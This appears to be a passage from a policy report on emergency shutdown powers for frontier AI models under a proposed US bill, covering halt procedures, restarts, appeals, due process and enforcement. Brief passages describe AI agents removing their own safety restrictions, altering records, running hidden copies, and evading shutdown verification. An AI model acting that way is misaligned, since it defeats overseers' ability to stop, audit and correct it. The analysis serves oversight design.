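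## Stopping safely and starting again

Stopping a model can itself cause harm, because people may be relying on it. A hospital might use it to summarise patients' records, and a utility to decide which repairs to make first. Security teams use models to find and fix flaws, so a halt can weaken their defences while attackers switch to another model.

In February 2024 Change Healthcare, which handled payments and insurance claims for much of the American health system, disconnected its systems to contain a ransomware attack. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and some hospitals went weeks without normal payments. In an American Hospital Association survey of almost 1,000 hospitals, 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care. The attackers had already damaged some systems, so the disconnection caused only part of the disruption, but few hospitals had a substitute ready.

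Companies that build their work around one AI model face a similar risk. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that a government order could interrupt their business unless they have a second system that can take over immediately. It is unclear how many hospitals and utilities have one, and H.R. 9917 would not require anyone to find out. A hospital may not know which model it depends on if the model is inside software it bought.

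Stopping a system can also disable a safeguard that was preventing an accident. Perez describes an oil train parked overnight in July 2013 on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Its engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept pressurized. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

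A bank that uses a model to screen payments for fraud has a milder version of this problem. If the model stops, the bank can either let payments through unchecked (failing open) or block them all (failing closed). It should decide which to do before an emergency.

### How chemical plants shut down

Chemical engineers have long had to plan for shutdowns that are themselves dangerous. Suppose two chemicals react in a vessel and give off heat, while a pump circulates water around the vessel to cool it. If an operator cuts all the power, the pump stops but the reaction continues. The vessel gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction, and the rising pressure can burst the vessel or release toxic gas. A safer shutdown stops the supply of chemicals first and keeps the cooling running until the reaction has died down.

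The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, that requires plants holding large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals to have written procedures that specify when an emergency shutdown is necessary and make qualified operators responsible for it. A parallel Environmental Protection Agency rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Operating procedures*, requires an emergency shutdown to happen "in a safe and timely manner".

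Both rules also require instructions for starting up after an emergency shutdown. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* explains that start-up has different limits from normal operation, such as a limit on how quickly to heat the equipment. If a plant shuts down to change its process, staff must update the procedures before restarting.

The worker who notices a danger may have no authority to shut the plant down. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of a unit order one. An AI developer could let any engineer recommend a halt and name someone on each shift who can order it. H.R. 9917 does not require a written shutdown procedure or a named person who can order a halt.

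Attackers can also target the shutdown system. In 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the plant's safety controllers. Perez writes that they discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. An attacker who gained control of an AI developer's shut-off could likewise cut off every hospital using the model, so the developer needs to protect the shut-off as carefully as the model.

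### A halt in order

If a model's agents have started to remove their own safety restrictions and the developer expects serious damage within a day, there is time for a controlled stop.

The developer first tells the organisations that depend on the model when it will stop and what will replace it. This warning should go through a channel the agents cannot read. The developer then moves critical users to a backup or an earlier version, and checks that the replacement works before cutting off the original.

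Meanwhile, the developer narrows what the model can do. It might suspend the accounts involved and remove the model's ability to run code or browse the web, but let the model keep answering questions. This limits the danger while the remaining users prepare. The developer then stops inference.

The developer has to start preserving the evidence before that point. The model's weights are safe in storage, but an agent's working memory, which could show what the agent was about to do, may disappear when its processes end. The developer should therefore copy that memory first, to a place the agent cannot reach. Finally, the developer confirms that the model has stopped and that no jobs are still running elsewhere.

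The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers these steps unevenly:

| Step | Required | DHS must consider | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn dependent operators | Notice of the order and its likely effects, where practicable | | A minimum notice period |
| Move critical users | | Switching to a backup or earlier version | A duty on hospitals or utilities to have a backup |
| Narrow functions | Ability to suspend accounts and patterns of use | Slowing the model or disabling a capability | |
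| Stop inference | Ability to stop inference and shut the system down | | Ending agents' jobs on other companies' servers |
| Preserve weights and records | Model weights and telemetry | | Records held by customers and cloud companies |
| Confirm | Confirmation to the Secretary, followed by a federal check | | Checking that critical users have switched safely |

The bill requires the company to notify users "as soon as practicable" after an order, so a hospital might learn of the halt only when the model stops answering. It also does not specify the order of the steps.

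A fixed order would be a mistake, however, because some dangers leave no time for a controlled stop. Suppose moving critical users takes four hours and reduces the cost of the halt from $50 million to $10 million. Waiting saves $40 million, so it is worthwhile only if the model is likely to cause less than $10 million of harm an hour in the meantime. Above that rate, the developer should stop the model immediately and warn users at the same time. CISA could require developers to prepare both a controlled and an immediate procedure, and to state who chooses between them.

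### Backups that work

The easiest backup is usually an earlier version from the same developer, because customers can switch to it with few changes to their software. After the June directive, Anthropic's other models stayed online, so customers could switch to those. But an earlier version may share the fault that led to the halt. If attackers have taken over the developer's servers, none of its models is a safe replacement.

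Another company's model is more independent, but it may respond differently to the same instructions, so a hospital would have to test it in advance. The other company may also lack the capacity for the new users. Suppose three developers handle 40, 35 and 25 percent of all requests, and each is using 80 percent of its capacity. If the largest stops, the other two can take on only 15 of its 40 percentage points. Hospitals and utilities would then compete with everyone else for that capacity, unless developers had agreed in advance to serve them first.

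Perez would go further and require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption. A hospital would have to be able to triage patients, and a bank to authorise payments. He finds that existing continuity rules for health data, electricity and banking cover emergencies and recovery, but none requires an organisation to provide its service without AI. He would also require the authority that orders halts to keep its own plan, which must not depend on the systems it may stop.

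This duty would protect people even if every available model were unsafe. But an organisation would have to keep paying and training staff to do work that a model normally does, which removes part of the reason for using one. Regulators could reasonably limit the duty to services whose loss would endanger lives within hours or days.

Even a good backup cannot undo what an agent has already done. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover. He suggests limiting such damage by delaying some irreversible actions, for example holding large payments briefly or keeping deleted files recoverable.

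### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has the clearest example of a halt that ended with a planned return. The Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of a common airliner, entered service in 2017. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software automatically pushed the nose down if the plane seemed to be climbing too steeply. The plane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so if that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

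On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not ground the model. It ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for countering the nose-down movement involved in the crash, while Boeing worked on new software. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if the problem was not fixed. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard.

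China grounded the model on March 11, and the European regulator did so the next day. The FAA still said it saw no basis for a grounding. On March 13 it issued an emergency order after receiving satellite data and wreckage evidence that suggested similarities between the two crashes. Perez notes that it was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act, though it acted before anyone had established the cause.

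The order took effect immediately for American airlines and in American airspace. Planes already in the air could continue to their "soonest planned landing", because a plane cannot stop safely in mid-flight.

Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to stay off if they disagreed. The new version would also act only once each time it detected a steep angle, and Boeing limited its force so that pilots could always overcome it with the controls. Airlines had to install the software, separate some wiring, test the sensors and fly each plane without passengers before returning it to service. Pilots needed new procedures and simulator training.

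The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the original certification work on the 737 MAX. This time its own pilots flew the modified plane, and regulators from Europe, Canada and Brazil took part in the evaluation. The FAA also took back the job of approving each newly built MAX for flight.

The FAA lifted its grounding order on the Boeing 737 MAX on November 18, 2020, after twenty months. American Airlines resumed passenger flights in late December, Europe approved the plane in January 2021, and Chinese airlines waited until January 2023 to fly it again. The plane's return did not depend on finishing the accident investigations, and Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022.

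The FAA handled the 737 MAX's return to service much better than it timed the grounding. It knew after the first crash that MCAS was dangerous, and grounding the plane then would have prevented the second crash. Grounding the 737 MAX was easier than halting a popular AI service would be, because fewer than 400 of the planes were in service worldwide and airlines could use other aircraft for many of the flights.

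### What a restart rule needs

H.R. 9917 has no comparable process for restarting a system. The House text sets no limit on how long an order may last and no conditions for lifting it, and Perez reads the introduced version the same way. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If it fixes the fault after that, the bill gives it no procedure for asking again. The required federal check establishes only whether the company obeyed the order, so the Secretary could also lift a halt without any evidence that the system had become safer.

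A restart rule should begin with the reason for the halt. If the order names a specific fault, the company knows what to fix and the authority cannot keep adding new demands. But the cause of an AI system's behaviour may be much harder to find than the fault in MCAS, because engineers often cannot trace it to a particular part of the model.

The Boeing 787 is a precedent for restarting a system before the cause of its failure is known. The FAA grounded it in January 2013 after two incidents in which lithium-ion batteries overheated. Flights resumed about three months later, before investigators had determined why the batteries failed. Boeing had redesigned the battery and put it in a steel enclosure that would contain a fire and vent the smoke outside. An AI developer could similarly return a model to service without internet access while it looked for the cause. This would be less secure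 than the steel enclosure, because a model might try to get around the restriction.

Someone must then test the fix. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to update the software for Autosteer, its automatic steering feature. The update added warnings and restrictions, and owners could keep driving their cars. Four months later, the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update worked because there had been more crashes. An AI developer should recreate the original incident and check that the repaired system behaves safely. Outside testers should also try variations, since a fix may block one version of an attack and miss another.

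The person who accepts the result should be independent of the developer. CAISI could do the testing, but it would need access to the repaired model and the records from the halt. The authority should also have a deadline, perhaps ten days, to accept the evidence or explain in writing what is missing. Without a deadline, officials could avoid blame for another incident by never deciding.

The company can then restore access in stages, as Anthropic did in June when Mythos 5 returned to approved organisations before Fable 5 returned to the public. Each stage must last long enough to reveal a rare fault. Suppose a model normally handles 100 million requests a day and a fault appears once in 10 million. With 1 percent of the traffic, the company would see the fault about once every ten days, and would need 30 days for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. With 10 percent of the traffic,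 it would have the same chance after three days. This method suits faults whose first appearance would do little damage. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the company has to find the fault in testing before anybody regains access.

Perez proposes that emergency orders expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. The FAA's orders lasted until the planes met the conditions for return. With an expiry date, the government has to justify continuing a halt, whereas with conditions the company has to prove that its system is safe. Conditions also let the length of a halt depend on how long the problem takes to resolve. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA grounded similar planes until airlines had inspected them, and flights resumed within three weeks.

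Congress could let an initial shut-off order expire after a few days and require any longer order to state the conditions for ending it.

### Easy stops and costly stops

People may stop a system too readily when stopping is easy and causes little disruption, and wait too long when it causes a lot. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranks that could make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston ran a campaign about its escalator stop buttons after the fatal accident of February 2026. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

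Easy access leads to misuse. Perez reports that one British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in a year, causing more than 4,100 minutes of delays. Modern trains reduce the harm by applying the brakes only if the alarm is used at a platform. Between stations, the alarm alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. An AI company could similarly let any employee pause a single agent immediately but send alarms about the whole model to a senior engineer.

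People who raise an alarm also need to know that somebody has received it. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the bill to create a federal halt power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. The June directive partly supports his view, since it cut off far more people than it named. But agencies with the power to stop something dangerous have also been too slow to use it, as the FAA was after the Lion Air crash and the NRC was at Davis-Besse.

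Backups reduce the pressure to delay a shutdown. In the earlier example, a $50 million shutdown was better than doing nothing only if the probability of harm was above 6.25 percent. If backups cut the cost to $10 million, the threshold falls to 1.25 percent. Officials would probably order more unnecessary shutdowns, but the total cost of these would rise only if there were more than five times as many. Maintaining the backups would use up part of this saving.

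However, a backup requirement could make the developer less willing to stop. A company that voluntarily halts its model could permanently lose customers who can easily switch to a competitor. Senator Kennedy's bill leaves the decision entirely to the company and does not address that incentive. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary could order the halt if the company hesitated, but only after a covered incident had occurred.

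## Appeals, courts and protection against misuse

Under H.R. 9917, a company that believes a halt order is mistaken could challenge it before the Secretary of Homeland Security, who issued it, or in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit). The halt would normally continue while the challenge was pending.

### From the order to a judge

If the Secretary issued an order at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027, the U.S. House of Representatives bill would set this timetable:

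| Date | Step | Effect on the halt |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, noon | Secretary issues the order | Begins as soon as the company can carry it out |
| March 3, noon | Last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider | Continues |
| March 8 | Secretary's deadline to answer a request made on March 3; silence counts as refusal | Continues unless the Secretary changes the order |
| April 30 | Last day to petition the D.C. Circuit | Continues unless the court suspends it |
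| No deadline | Secretary reports to Congress | None |

The bill does not require a company to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order before suing, so the company could go to court within hours. But it may have to pursue one route at a time, because the D.C. Circuit usually won't review an order while the same company is asking the agency to reconsider it. A company that used its full 48 hours and got no answer would wait seven days for a refusal.

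Counting silence as refusal prevents the Secretary from blocking a court case by never answering. It also lets the Secretary refuse without giving a reason, and the bill does not require the order to include an explanation for the company. Courts normally judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time. If it gave none, judges might send the order back for an explanation and leave the halt in place.

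To resume service before a final ruling, the company would need a stay, which temporarily suspends the order. Judges consider how likely the company is to win, whether it faces irreparable harm, and how a stay would affect others and the public. They can decide an urgent request within days, but a final ruling takes much longer. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic on September 25, nearly seven months after the formal determination on March 3.

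The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so it would lose almost $10 million of revenue in the seven days before a lack of response counts as a refusal. A company earning $36.5 billion a year would lose $700 million. Either company could also lose customers permanently.

### Customers without an appeal

Under the bill, only the company that receives the order may appeal it. Hospitals and businesses that depend on the model receive notice where practicable but have no right to challenge the halt.

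A hospital could try suing under the general law on federal agencies. The government would probably cite *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that consumers could not challenge federal milk-price orders because Congress had given only dairies a right to appeal. The hospital could reply that H.R. 9917 does not make its appeal process exclusive. In 2025 the Supreme Court let shops challenge a federal refusal to approve a manufacturer's vaping products, but under a statute that allowed appeals by "any person adversely affected". Congress could add those words to H.R. 9917.

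Users have even less protection when the company suspends their own accounts. The bill requires a company to be able to suspend any user the Secretary identifies as a risk, and it gives that user no hearing. A journalist whom the Secretary singled out for her reporting could cite *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), which bars officials from coercing a private company into punishing speech on their behalf, but she would first have to find out who had asked for the suspension.

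### Acting before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking property without due process, which usually means giving the owner a hearing first. Courts have long made an exception for emergencies. The most useful precedent for AI halts is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981).

A 1977 law on surface coal mining required the Interior Secretary to close all or part of a mine immediately if an inspection found a violation that put the public in imminent danger or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. Coal companies argued that the government had to hear them before closing a mine. The trial judge agreed that the procedure was unconstitutional, partly because he considered the criteria too subjective.

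The Supreme Court reversed the lower court. It held that protecting health and safety can justify closing a mine before a hearing, that the criteria for closure were specific enough, and that prompt hearings afterwards gave mine owners due process. An owner could request temporary relief, and the Interior Secretary had to respond within five days. A closure also expired after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing at or near the mine.

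Under *Hodel*, Congress can probably authorise an AI halt without a prior hearing, but the case does not settle whether H.R. 9917 provides enough protection afterwards. The bill has the same five-day deadline, but the Secretary can meet it by doing nothing, and a halt never expires. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that New York could suspend a racehorse trainer before a hearing, but ruled against the state because its law did not ensure a prompt hearing afterwards. An AI company could make the same complaint if the Secretary refused its request by not responding. The government would answer that the company can go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

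The bill's criteria are also vaguer than the mining law's. Inspectors can look for an unstable slope above a road, but officials may disagree about whether a model is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Because the bill requires only that an incident "has occurred", the Secretary could order a halt weeks after the company had contained the danger. By then, there would be no emergency like the one that justified skipping the hearing in *Hodel*.

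When there is time, the D.C. Circuit has required officials to share evidence before acting, even in national security cases. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the government should first have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

The same court rejected Anthropic's due-process claim this September. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the judges found that the Pentagon had promptly given the company its reasons and a chance to contest them. Adding a requirement to do both to H.R. 9917 would make a halt easier to defend in court.

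### Free speech

Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as speech under the First Amendment. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, said she was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output is speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech.

Even if output is speech, the government has a strong case when it halts a model for something the model did, such as breaking into another company's computers. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to close a bookshop used for prostitution, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. In January 2025, the Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American distribution, although some 170 million Americans used TikTok. The Court assumed that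 the First Amendment applied and accepted the government's concern about Chinese access to users' data.

A company has a better constitutional case against an order that targets what its model may discuss. Courts usually apply their strictest test to rules based on content, so a graduated response, such as an order to stop answering questions about a virus, could be harder to defend than a complete shutdown.

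Adam Thierer told Reason that a mandated kill switch over a communications technology would be "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". His concern applies mainly to the power to order a halt. A switch that only the developer can use, as in Senator Kennedy's bill, gives officials no legal power over a model's output, although they could still pressure the company informally.

### Who pays for a mistaken halt

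The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, but courts rarely apply this to safety measures. The Supreme Court ruled that Virginia did not have to pay for the value of cedar trees it cut down because they carried a disease of apple trees (*Miller v. Schoene*, 1928). In 2002 it held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. An AI developer would therefore probably receive no compensation for a halt of a few weeks.

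Its customers would have an even weaker claim. During the First World War the government requisitioned a steel company's output, and a buyer lost a valuable contract for some of that steel. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the buyer was not entitled to payment, because the government had taken the steel and not the contract.

Congress could compensate owners anyway. Compensation would spread the cost of protecting the public, and the prospect of paying it might discourage careless orders. It could also make officials too reluctant to order a shutdown, as concern about the owner's costs did at the Davis-Besse reactor. As a compromise, Congress could provide compensation only if a court found that the order had no reasonable basis, and could pay it from general federal funds so that the agency's budget did not influence its decision.

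### The drilling moratorium of 2010

The 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling shows how a court may treat a sweeping federal halt. In late May, after the Macondo blowout, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar stopped most drilling in water more than 500 feet deep for six months. The order halted work on 33 wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supplied the rigs, sued.

On June 22 Judge Martin Feldman in New Orleans blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". As Perez explains, Feldman faulted the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department's report had also implied that outside engineers endorsed the six-month halt, but several of them said publicly that they did not.

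On July 12 the department withdrew the order and issued another. The new moratorium prohibited drilling based on the rigs' equipment instead of water depth. It came with a much fuller explanation but stopped most of the same work. Feldman held the department in contempt and awarded Hornbeck more than $500,000 in legal fees. An appeals court reversed his ruling because his injunction had covered only the first order. Salazar lifted the second moratorium on October 12, seven weeks early.

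Rigs left the Gulf and permits for new wells fell sharply. Perez notes that two drilling companies later went bankrupt, and he cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost about 60,000 jobs. Federal economists estimated in September 2010 that the moratorium would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. The spill was also hurting the Gulf economy, so it is hard to say how much of the damage the moratorium caused.

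H.R. 9917 avoids the main flaw Feldman found, because each order must respond to an incident at one company. A court could still object if the Secretary halted all of a developer's models after an incident involving only one. The bill also doesn't stop the Secretary from reissuing an order after losing in court. Reissuing an order is useful if the danger is real and the first order was badly explained, but an administration could also do it to wear down a company. Congress could require any second order about the same incident to go back to the same judges, with a deadline of a few days. It should also let suppliers and customers sue, since a supplier successfully challenged the first moratorium.

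### Powers to cut communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 already lets the President close radio stations or put them under government control after proclaiming a war, a public peril or another national emergency. A 1942 amendment extended the power to wire communications, but only for a war or the threat of one. When the government takes control of a station, the President must set fair compensation. An owner who considers the amount too low receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more.

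Lawyers disagree about whether section 706 applies to the internet. The government might argue that the wires connecting a data centre fall under the 1942 amendment, but it could use that power only if there were at least a threat of war.

In June 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper proposed more specific powers in a bill that would have let the President declare a cyber emergency and DHS impose measures on critical infrastructure. The measures would have had to be the least disruptive feasible and would have expired after 30 days unless renewed. The sponsors said this was narrower than section 706, but critics called it an "internet kill switch". After Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access in January 2011, the sponsors introduced a version that expressly denied the President authority to shut down the internet. Neither version became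 law, partly because, according to Reason, opponents feared for free speech and thought central control would create a single point of failure. H.R. 9917 covers far fewer companies, but it has no expiry date and no requirement to choose the least disruptive measure.

A third power, to shut down mobile networks in a crisis, rests on Standard Operating Procedure 303, which the public has mostly not seen. After the London bombings of July 2005, authorities cut mobile service in New York's road tunnels for fear that someone would use a phone to set off a bomb. Federal officials and the phone companies then agreed on the procedure, which covers how to shut down and restore the networks and lists questions that officials ask before approving a shutdown.

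The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, requested the document in 2012, a year after San Francisco's transit agency had cut mobile service in its stations to hinder a protest. DHS withheld almost all of it. EPIC won in the trial court, but in *EPIC v. DHS* (2015) the D.C. Circuit accepted that releasing the procedure could endanger lives by helping someone get around it. That concern is a reasonable basis for withholding passwords and contact details, but a weaker one for withholding the standard for ordering a shutdown, because the public then cannot tell whether officials followed it. The ruling might also help DHS keep an AI shutdown protocol secret.

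### Punishing and favouring companies

The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* reports that critics fear a shutdown power could become a political weapon. H.R. 9917 would give that power to an administration that had already banned Anthropic from federal work and called the company "radical left".

Two federal courts disagreed about whether that ban was retaliation. In August, a California judge ruled that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk because the company criticised the administration (Berg, 2026, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). In September, the D.C. Circuit rejected the retaliation claim 2–1 in a separate case about the company's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

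Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit's reasoning that a company must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government acted against it, and that the speech caused the action. The court found that Anthropic had proved the first two but not the third. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a share of a $200 million contract despite the company's years of similar advocacy, and acted against it only after it refused a contract term. The Defense Secretary had denounced Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", but the majority held that such language is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official acted lawfully. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute did not authorise the exclusion at all.

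The D.C. Circuit would also hear appeals under H.R. 9917, so a company that suspected that a halt was political would face the same problem of proof. The bill defines a covered incident so broadly that the Secretary could often point to a real one. But judges may now be more sceptical of officials' stated reasons. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents why courts have stopped presuming that this administration acts properly.

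An administration can also favour a company by leaving its dangerous model running. The bill says the Secretary "may" order a halt, and under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts generally do not review an agency's decision not to act, so a better appeals process would not address this kind of favouritism.

### Safeguards and the speed of an emergency

Criteria written and published beforehand do not delay an emergency order. Judges can compare the order with them, and a company can use them to show that the government treated a rival differently. The administration's framework for reviewing frontier models was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. Newer proposals are not much clearer. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that a House outline called the SAFE AI Act would allow halts for a "serious and immediate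 danger" and California's latest recommendations refer to an "emergency", but the published summaries do not specify what evidence would be enough. Officials can publish the kinds of evidence they will accept and still keep exact alarm thresholds confidential.

Requiring several signatures delays a halt and offers little protection if all the signers serve the same President. A judge is more independent. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a bill drafted by Anthropic under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal trial judge in Washington to suspend a model. No other agency could halt a model on its own. The model would have to pose an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an escape from its developer's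 control.

Anthropic has an interest in making halts difficult because it would be subject to its own bill, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The draft's $1 billion damage threshold is probably too high for an emergency power, since agents could break into dozens of companies without causing that much harm.

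Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but even that may be too slow. Suppose a judge needs six hours and always decides correctly, a mistaken halt costs $50 million a day, and officials are as likely to be right as wrong. If officials can act first but must get a judge's approval within 72 hours, a mistaken halt that lasts the full 72 hours costs $150 million. Acting first is better than waiting only if a real emergency causes more than $25 million of harm an hour. If the judge must rule within 24 hours of the halt, that figure falls to about $8 million. Quick review therefore makes letting officials act first less risky.

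Under federal surveillance law, the Attorney General can approve wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent at once in an emergency, but must apply to a special court within seven days. Congress could similarly let the Secretary halt a model immediately and have the order lapse after 72 hours unless a judge extended it.

Making shut-off orders expire automatically does not slow the first halt, but renewing them can become routine. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, for more than four decades.

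Reports to Congress also cause no delay if they follow the order, but they are a weak check alone. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been able to cancel an official's order only by passing a law, which the President can veto. Before the November elections, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). A report can still lead to hearings or help a company in court if it arrives in time. A 48-hour deadline would be practical if the Secretary could add details later. The Secretary should also have to report any halt that CISA's staff recommended but the Secretary refused, because Congress might otherwise never learn that an administration had protected a favoured company.

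## Enforcement: inspections, penalties and systems out of reach

A halt order ends the danger only if the company obeys it, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it has. If a developer cuts off its customers but keeps the model running for its own staff, this looks to the public like a complete shutdown. The regulator therefore needs evidence from inside the company or from the cloud companies that host its models.

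### Checking that a model has stopped

Under H.R. 9917, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company that receives an order must confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has complied. The Secretary of Homeland Security must then verify this through an audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. The Secretary's duty to verify begins only when the company confirms, so a company could postpone the check by saying nothing. The Secretary could open an investigation in the meantime, but it would be simpler to put a deadline for confirmation in every order.

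The confirmation shows only what the company says it did. It is still useful, because knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime that carries up to five years in prison. The bill does not specify who must sign, but an executive who had to sign personally would have a strong reason to check that the confirmation was accurate first.

A large service runs many copies of a model at once, often in other companies' data centres. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*, customers can use Anthropic's Claude models through the three largest cloud platforms, run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An inspector who checked only the servers that Anthropic manages could miss copies on all three.

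Telemetry can show that requests to the known servers have fallen to zero, which is good evidence that the public service has stopped, but it cannot detect a copy that an engineer or an agent has started on a server outside the recording system. An agent might also alter the records, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July.

An audit can compare the company's account with records that other companies keep. If a developer claims to have stopped a model that used 40 percent of its chips, but the chips are as busy as before, auditors should ask what the chips are running. The developer may have given them to another model. Cloud bills are a weaker check than measurements of actual use, because some of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for computing capacity it does not use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

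Inspectors who visit a data centre can examine the machines directly, but only in that building and on that day. If one of 20 sites is running a hidden copy and inspectors visit five at random, they have a 25 percent chance of visiting that site, and even then they may not recognise the copy. Barnett and colleagues consider regular inspections of data centres technically feasible today. But they give their lowest grade to software that monitors what the chips are computing, and warn that it may be easier to subvert than other methods.

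A company could also refuse to let inspectors in. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner objects. It later made an exception for mines, which the government has long regulated closely, but AI companies probably do not qualify yet. CISA should therefore have a warrant application ready when the Secretary issues an order.

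The bill's subpoena power is broader than its power to issue orders, because the text does not limit subpoenas to covered entities. CISA could demand usage records from a cloud company as well as emails and testimony from the developer. Subpoenas are a good way to establish who knew that a copy was still running, but recipients can contest them in court, so the process may take weeks.

No combination of these tools can prove that a model is not running anywhere. CISA could make concealment harder by asking each cloud company separately to confirm that it has stopped its copies of the model. The developer could then hide a running copy only with another company's help or on a server nobody knew about.

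### What the fines would cost

H.R. 9917 sets maximum fines of $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of its emergency provisions. The higher maximum also applies if a company stops its model but fails to preserve the weights or to notify its users where practicable.

Anthropic's stock market filing gives the newest revenue figure for a large developer. EconoTimes reports that the company put its run-rate revenue at about $81 billion as of October 31. This annualises 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, so it is an estimate of the current pace of sales. Anthropic says that nobody outside the company has verified the underlying data. The $17 billion of revenue it reported for July to September is a firmer basis for comparison:

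| Company and measure | Revenue a day | $2 million as a share | $20 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest covered company, at $500 million a year | $1.4 million | 146% | 1,460% |
| Anthropic, July to September | $185 million | 1.1% | 10.8% |
| Anthropic, run rate on October 31 | $222 million | 0.9% | 9.0% |

The same maximum penalty could ruin the smallest covered company within weeks and cost Anthropic about a tenth of its revenue. The Secretary could impose a smaller penalty, and would have to consider the company's culpability, its past violations and whether it had self-reported the violation.

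PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for the third quarter, which implies a profit of about $20 million a day. The higher fine, at its maximum, would take roughly all of that profit. But adjusted profit leaves out some costs, and Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year.

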